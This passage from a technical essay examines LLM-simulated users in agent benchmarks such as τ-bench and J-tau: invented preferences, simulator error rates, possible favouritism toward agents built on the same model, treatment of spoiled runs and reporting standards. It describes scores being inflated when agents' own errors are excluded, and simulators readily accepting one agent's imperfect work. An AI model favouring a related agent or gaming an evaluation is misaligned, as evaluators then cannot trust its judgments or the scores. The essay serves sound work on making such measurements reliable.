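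The change for individual simulators ranged from a 15.5-point fall to a 7.3-point rise. Repeating the test with different descriptions typically moved a simulator's score by 8.0 points on airline tasks and 5.9 points on retail tasks, so a small change in a single run is weak evidence of a real difference.

Zhu and colleagues call this a realistic stress test, but they didn't have people complete the τ-bench tasks. The comparison in *CUEing User Simulators* suggests that the stress may not be realistic. When GPT-5.4 Mini played each user from a description inferred from a participant's own session, without example messages, the agent's success rate was 0.50, compared with 0.61 with people. The simulated user caused 65% of the labelled failures, compared with 21% for people. A model can apparently imitate someone's style and still make mistakes that the person wouldn't.

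In the transcripts of two airline tasks, the instruction to sound like a real person interfered with the simulated user's assigned goal. In one, the customer has to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but a simulated user with a hesitant style answers "ahh yes please go ahead and cancel it" at the first attempt. In the other, a terse user tells the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancels four when the customer wanted to cancel only two.

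Personal details could also lead the model to infer preferences that the profile doesn't state, such as that a student wants the cheapest flight. The researchers didn't test for this. An author who wants the realistic wording could keep the style commands and leave out the personal details.

Hand-written personality instructions also cause problems. When the researchers removed them from the original tasks, the average retail success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.4%. The instruction "You are extremely distraught" made Llama 3 write stage directions such as "*sobbing*", while GPT-4o just said it was upset. Mei Davis's profile describes her as sad, so her behavior may vary with the model that plays her.

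### People improvise as well

None of these studies measures how often people invent a preference. Seshadri and colleagues told participants not to make things up but didn't report how well they complied. In at least three of the six briefs they print, the participant has to ask to swap an item but isn't given a payment method. The participant would have to choose one unless the customer's account has only one.

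Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check each session for made-up facts, such as a user ID, and other signs of poor role-play. They kept only the sessions that passed. The instructions for this check don't mention preferences, so a session could pass even if the participant chose a card without support from the brief. One researcher graded a sample of 51 sessions by hand and failed 11, but the paper doesn't give the reasons. Because of the filter, the human reference data probably contain fewer invented facts than unfiltered sessions would.

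*CUEing User Simulators* groups inventing constraints with contradicting the task, choosing the wrong option and refusing a required confirmation. In its published example of that category, the brief calls for three checked bags, but the user says, "I'd like to add three bags to make it four total!" The paper attributes the error to the simulator, but the user appears to be a person, because the wording matches a session that Zhou and colleagues present as human. The user also picks the first of two gift cards, and it is unclear from the explanation whether the brief specified which one to choose.

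Annotators could count these inventions by marking participants' claims the same way they mark a simulated user's. With three sessions per task, they could also check whether different people fill the same gap differently. If two cards are equally attractive, three people will all pick the same one a quarter of the time by chance, so annotators would need to measure agreement over many tasks to tell whether people share a default.

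Even that count would describe people role-playing from a brief. A participant who chooses a card for a refund isn't affected by the choice. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from having a real need, and the difference matters most for choices that the brief leaves open.

### Should a simulated user form new preferences?

The argument for letting simulated users form preferences is that many real customers do so. When an agent offers them a morning or an evening flight, they think about their day and choose. A simulated user that always replies "either is fine" gives the agent no practice with such customers. On this view, a bound user (one who can't add to the profile) removes part of the agent's job.

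The argument for binding simulated users to their profiles is that a new preference can make a correct agent fail. Changing the answer key to match whatever the user says would fix that, but agents would then face different tasks. An agent that lists the easiest option first might nudge the user towards it and score better than one that presents the options neutrally. Someone comparing two agents couldn't tell whether one was better or had steered its users towards easier requests.

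Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different measurements. A test of how an agent helps people decide needs users whose choices can change during the conversation, and probably real people to judge the result. τ-bench tests whether an agent carries out a request under a fixed policy, so a simulated user that invents a preference is making an error, even if a real customer might have expressed that preference.

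The human studies don't weaken that conclusion, because a benchmark can make simulated users as brief, blunt and reticent as real people without letting them change the refund method in their profile.

### Drawing preferences in advance

For choices that real customers would make on the spot, a compromise is to draw a preference at random before the run and build both the profile and the answer key from it. In *AcCoRD*, the scenario also fixes triggered preferences beforehand.

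Suppose a survey finds that 60% of customers would choose the morning flight to Seattle, 30% would choose the evening one and 10% have no preference. An agent that always books the morning flight without asking would score 100% if the answer key listed only that flight. If the simulated users' preferences were drawn from the survey instead, that agent would score about 70%, while an agent that asks and follows the answer could still score 100%.

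Pass^k depends on when the author draws the preference. If the author draws a new preference for every run, the agent that never asks has a pass^4 of 0.7^4, or about 0.24. If the author draws one preference and keeps it for all four runs, the agent either succeeds every time or fails every time, so its pass^4 averages 0.70 over many draws. Keeping the preference fixed is better because pass^k is meant to measure consistency on one task. Every agent should also get the same set of draws, so that none has easier customers by luck.

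The survey needs only about 90 respondents to estimate a 60% share to within 10 percentage points. They should see the options in random order and without a recommendation, or their answers will reflect the influence of whoever presented the options. If a task has several open choices, it is safer to copy one respondent's complete set of answers than to draw each answer separately, which might produce a profile that combines a very tight budget with a wish for the most expensive seat.

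If the only goal is to prevent agents from guessing, the benchmark author can make every option equally likely without running a survey. The average score is then for a made-up mix of customers, but the comparison between agents is still fair.

Preferences drawn in advance can't cover an option the author didn't foresee. A rule covers more situations than a fixed answer. For example, "you want the evening flight unless the morning one is at least $30 cheaper" still works if the agent finds a different fare. A choice the rule doesn't cover is like any other question the profile doesn't answer.

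## Choosing a simulator, handling spoiled runs and reporting the result

A benchmark author choosing a model to play the user has to measure each candidate's errors directly, because the agent's score is a poor guide. On telecom tasks, Jain and Sandhu found that one agent earned the same mean reward of 0.947 whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini played the user. But Sonnet followed all of its instructions in only 47.4% of those conversations, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1 mini.

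### Comparing candidates by their errors

For J-tau, the Japanese version of τ-bench, Yano and colleagues considered three models as the simulated user, all with downloadable weights and able to run on eight H100 GPUs. One, Qwen3-235B, already plays the user in τ²-bench tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The other two, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B, score highly on τ-bench as agents. Yano and colleagues paired each candidate with three agents: GLM-5.2, Qwen3.5-397B and the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B.

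GPT-5.6 Sol judged the conversations. It labelled the errors in each user utterance by type and severity. The types were those in τ-bench's review tool, such as hallucination and premature disclosure, plus a new one for non-fluent Japanese. An error counted as critical if it affected the evaluation result. The table shows the percentage of conversations with any user error, followed by the percentage with a critical one.

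| Model playing the user | GLM-5.2 as agent | Qwen3.5-397B as agent | Qwen3.5-9B as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8 / 23.9 | 62.0 / 22.1 | 53.7 / 18.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.6 / 50.0 | 77.0 / 45.6 | 65.6 / 34.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.3 / 49.3 | 83.6 / 52.3 | 70.3 / 41.7 |

GLM-5.2 had the lowest error rates with every agent, so Yano and colleagues made it the default simulator. It still makes a critical error in about one conversation in five. These rates are for conversations in Japanese, and at least some of the models might do better in English.

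The table doesn't include confidence intervals. If each rate came from one run of all 278 tasks, a rate near 24% would be uncertain by about 5 points either way, which is much less than GLM-5.2's lead. The judge's mistakes could matter more. If the judge had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the true rates behind 23.9% and 50.0% would be about 20% and 57%, so GLM-5.2 would still be the best choice, by a wider margin.

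A critical error doesn't always make the agent fail. With GLM-5.2 in both roles, 85 of the 834 trials in J-tau's main results failed (about 10%), and the judge attributed 43 of those failures to the user. If the error study covered a similar mix of tasks, the agent succeeded in more than half of the conversations with a critical user error. Some of these errors may have helped the agent, and it may have recovered from others.

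The any-error rate is less useful for choosing a simulator because it includes awkward Japanese, which affects how human the simulator sounds, not how faithfully it follows its profile. Neither rate counts invented preferences separately, so an author who copies this method should also measure how often the simulator invents a preference when asked about something its profile doesn't cover.

### Checking for favouritism

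A simulator might be easier on an agent that runs on the same model. Yano and colleagues found no sign of this in GLM-5.2's error rates. But simulated users make more errors with some agents than with others, so comparing the same two agents across simulators is a fairer test.

The differences between agents are small and show no consistent favouritism by a simulator towards its own model. With Qwen3.5-397B as the user, the GLM-5.2 agent faced 4.4 points more critical errors than the Qwen3.5-397B agent. The gap fell to 1.8 points with GLM-5.2 as the user, which could reflect slight favouritism, but with Qwen3-235B as the user, the GLM-5.2 agent faced 3.0 points fewer critical errors than the Qwen3.5-397B agent.

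An error count can also miss favouritism that breaks no instruction, such as readily accepting one agent's imperfect work. In Zhou and colleagues' planted-fault test, only their own suite detected this favouritism. At a threshold that let through 5% of the biased sets of conversations, their suite kept 98% of the sound ones, compared with 10% for the best earlier suite.

The tasks can also favour a model. To find faulty τ-bench tasks, Yano and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 on each task three times and focused on those it failed at least twice. A faulty task that GLM-5.2 passed could stay in the benchmark and lower other agents' scores. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that the check may reflect GLM-5.2's biases. It is safer to use several model families for the trial runs and, where possible, a simulator from a family that none of the compared agents belong to.

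### Keep, drop or re-run

Even the best simulator will spoil some runs by making a critical error, such as inventing a preference that the answer key doesn't allow. The benchmark author can keep those runs, drop them, run them again or score them by hand.

Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy. With a faithful user, the agent succeeds in 50% of runs on hard tasks and 90% on easy ones, so its true score is 70%. The simulated user spoils 40% of the hard runs and 5% of the easy ones, and the agent succeeds in 20% of spoiled runs. Keeping every run gives a score of about 62%.

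Dropping the spoiled runs makes the score too high because hard tasks lose more runs and so count for less. Out of 100 runs of each kind, 60 hard runs remain, with 30 successes on average, and 95 easy runs remain, with 85.5. The score is 115.5 out of 155, or 74.5%.

Most authors could avoid this without rerunning anything by averaging the clean runs within each task first and then averaging across tasks, which brings the score back to 70%. This method needs at least one clean run per task. About 2.6% of the hard tasks would have none with four runs per task, compared with 40% with only one run.

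Dropping spoiled runs is worse for pass^k. A task needs four clean runs to count toward pass^4, so with four runs per task, only 13% of the hard tasks would remain, compared with 81% of the easy ones. The reported pass^4 would be about 57%, when the true value is 36%.

Re-running each spoiled conversation until it is clean also restores the 70%, but takes about 36% more conversations in this example. The author should limit the number of attempts, because a task with a serious gap in its profile may never produce a clean run. After five attempts, only about 1% of the hard tasks here would still lack a clean run, so a task that reaches the limit without one probably needs a better profile.

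The decision to re-run a spoiled run must not depend on whether the agent succeeded. Lee and colleagues follow this rule in EHR-ChatQA. If an author re-ran only the spoiled failures, the spoiled runs that happened to succeed would still count, and the score would rise to 73%.

### When re-running gives the wrong answer

Re-running spoiled runs restores the true score only if, within each task, the runs that the simulated user spoils are no harder or easier for the agent than the others. This fails if a confused agent asks more questions that the profile doesn't answer, leading the user to invent more answers. The clean runs are then mostly those in which the agent was already doing well.

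Suppose the agent loses track in half of its runs on hard tasks. When it is on track, it would succeed 90% of the time with a faithful user, and the simulator spoils 20% of runs. When it is lost, it would succeed 10% of the time, and the simulator spoils 60% of runs. On hard tasks overall, the agent would still succeed 50% of the time with a faithful user, and the simulator still spoils 40% of runs, but the agent succeeds in 63% of the clean runs.

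The true score is 70% in both columns of this table:

| Treatment of spoiled runs | Spoiling independent of success | Lost agent has more spoiled runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 62.3% | 66.3% |
| Drop them and pool the rest | 74.5% | 79.7% |
| Drop them and average by task | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Re-run only the failures | 73.0% | 78.9% |
| Re-run all of them until clean | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Resume from a faithful reply | 70.0% | 70.0% |

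In the second column, keeping the spoiled runs gives a better estimate than re-running them. Re-running can also bias the score the other way. If a careful agent asks a question that the profile doesn't answer and a careless one guesses, re-running removes many of the careful runs. With the same percentages reversed, re-running would give a score of 63%.

Evaluators can avoid this selection by resuming each spoiled run from a faithful reply, as in the replays that measure an invention's effect. The resumed run keeps the effects of the agent's earlier behavior, such as its confusion or the benefit of having asked a careful question. The method depends on finding every critical error, including those in successful runs, and on software that can restore the state before the error.

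Scoring by hand works when the simulated user has invented a choice. In the lamp exchange, for example, a reviewer can compare the final database with a corrected key that lists PayPal, as the user asked. The reviewer should also check spoiled runs that were marked as successes, because an agent that ignored the request and charged the credit card would match the original key. Scoring by hand doesn't work if the user ended the conversation early, because nobody can tell what the agent would have done next. The workload is manageable. In a benchmark with 200 hard and 200 easy runs, the reviewer would have 90 spoiled runs to score, which would take about 15 hours at ten minutes each.

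I would resume a spoiled run where possible and otherwise re-run it. I would also publish the score with the spoiled runs kept in. If the two scores rank the agents differently, the ranking depends on how the author treated the simulated user's mistakes.

### Failures that belong to the agent

Authors also have to be careful about which technical failures they exclude. τ-bench treated empty responses and malformed function calls as infrastructure errors. It retried them up to three times and excluded the run if the error persisted, even when the agent had caused the error. Under this rule, the small agent Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on airline tasks, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted the agent's own errors as failures, Qwen3.5-4B's score fell to 28.7%.

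J-tau now counts such errors as failures if the agent caused them and discards the run if the simulator did. Discarding those runs could still remove more hard runs than easy ones. NVIDIA's *tau2 bench* configuration has an option, off by default, to skip failed samples. Anyone who publishes a score should state whether an option like this was on.

### Freezing the simulator

Agents' scores are comparable only if every agent faces the same simulated user. The simulator's model, model version, prompt and sampling settings therefore have to stay the same for all agents.

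A newer version of the simulator model doesn't shift scores in a predictable direction. In *Rufus-Air*, replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 as the user raised all four agents' retail scores and lowered all four telecom scores. On the airline tasks, Nemotron-3-Super led with Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5 as the user, but an early version of Rufus-Air led by half a point with Sonnet 4.5. That lead is one episode in 200, so the change of leader could be chance.

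The prompt matters as much as the model, since translating GLM-5.2's standing rules into English was enough to change J-tau's retail ranking. Temperature affects how much the simulated user's answers vary, and published settings differ. Yao and colleagues ran τ-bench's user at temperature 1, while NVIDIA's configuration sets it to 0. At 0, a simulator may invent the same preference almost every time.

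Freezing a hosted model works only while its provider keeps it available. OpenAI's standard API stops accepting requests for a model once the company shuts it down. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI told developers on June 11, 2026 that it would remove older GPT-5 and o3 versions on December 11.

GPT-4.1, the simulator in the τ²-bench error study, may be the next simulator to be shut down. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced its removal from ChatGPT but left the API unchanged. However, the title of an October thread on OpenAI's developer forum gives January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If that is correct, nobody will be able to test a new agent against GPT-4.1 through the standard API after that date.

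Other people can still use old transcripts to count the simulated user's errors again, but the transcripts can't replace a simulator that is no longer available, because a new agent will ask different questions. The error rates measured for the old simulator don't apply to its replacement either.

Correcting old scores by a fixed amount is also unreliable, because changing the simulator can affect agents by different amounts. In *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*, switching the simulated user from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 raised Qwen3 235B's airline score by 4.8 points but left those of HyperCLOVA and the GPT-5.1 agent unchanged. In telecom, the same switch raised HyperCLOVA's score far more than the GPT-5.1 agent's. The author should therefore run every agent of interest with both simulators before the old one becomes unavailable. If an old agent is also unavailable, its score can't be updated.

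Downloadable weights avoid this problem as long as someone keeps a copy. The author should also record the numerical precision and the software that runs the model. J-tau uses the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, for example, so "GLM-5.2" alone doesn't fully identify its simulator.

### How published results identify the simulator

Inspect Evals' *Tau2* page, part of a collection of benchmark implementations hosted by the UK government, names the exact version of its user model, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. It also gives standard errors and compares its results with those on the τ²-bench leaderboard. With GPT-5 as the agent, the retail scores are 82.5% and 81.6%, and the standard error is 3.6 points. The page notes that its results come from one run per task with no message limit, while the leaderboard's come from four runs with a limit of 100 messages. For banking, it warns that its results aren't directly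 comparable because the agent searches the bank's documents differently.

Other tools name the simulator less precisely. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, uses "qwen-plus" by default. That name has no date, so two people who run the same command months apart might get different simulators. NVIDIA's configuration specifies "qwen-235b", which doesn't distinguish between releases of that model.

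Model reports sometimes don't identify the model that simulated the user. *Rufus-Air* compares its own scores with published ones and notes that the NVIDIA and Solar Open reports leave this out. Its table lists retail scores of 85.3% for Rufus-Air, with Sonnet 5 as the user, and 62.6% for Qwen3.5-122B, taken from NVIDIA's report. The gap is 22.7 points, but changing only the simulator moved another agent's retail score by 23.7 points, so these scores aren't enough to tell which agent is better.

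*HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* does better by reporting results under two named simulators. Its discussion says HyperCLOVA underperforms GPT-5.1 but does not mention that HyperCLOVA leads in telecom when GPT-5.1 simulates the user.

Each entry on Sierra's *𝜏-Bench leaderboard* links to the complete conversations and the code. This is more useful than a model name alone because readers can check for themselves whether the simulated user invented preferences.

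### What to report

A benchmark result should come with the following information:

- The simulator's exact version or weights, its full prompt, the sampling settings, the message limit and any reply checker. The report should also give the version of the tasks and answer keys.
- The reply policy for silent questions, covering facts, preferences and requests for consent, and whether the answer key accepts every outcome that the policy leaves open.
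- The rates of critical errors and invented preferences for each agent, with 95% intervals, the number of conversations and the number of silent questions. If a judge model did the counting, its sensitivity and specificity belong here too.
- The treatment of spoiled runs, how many there were for each agent, and the score with every run kept. Technical failures need a separate count that shows whether the agent or the simulator caused them.
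- Every agent's results under a second simulator, preferably from another model family. The author should choose the main simulator by its error rates before seeing the agents' scores, and print both sets of results instead of an average, which could hide a change in the ranking.
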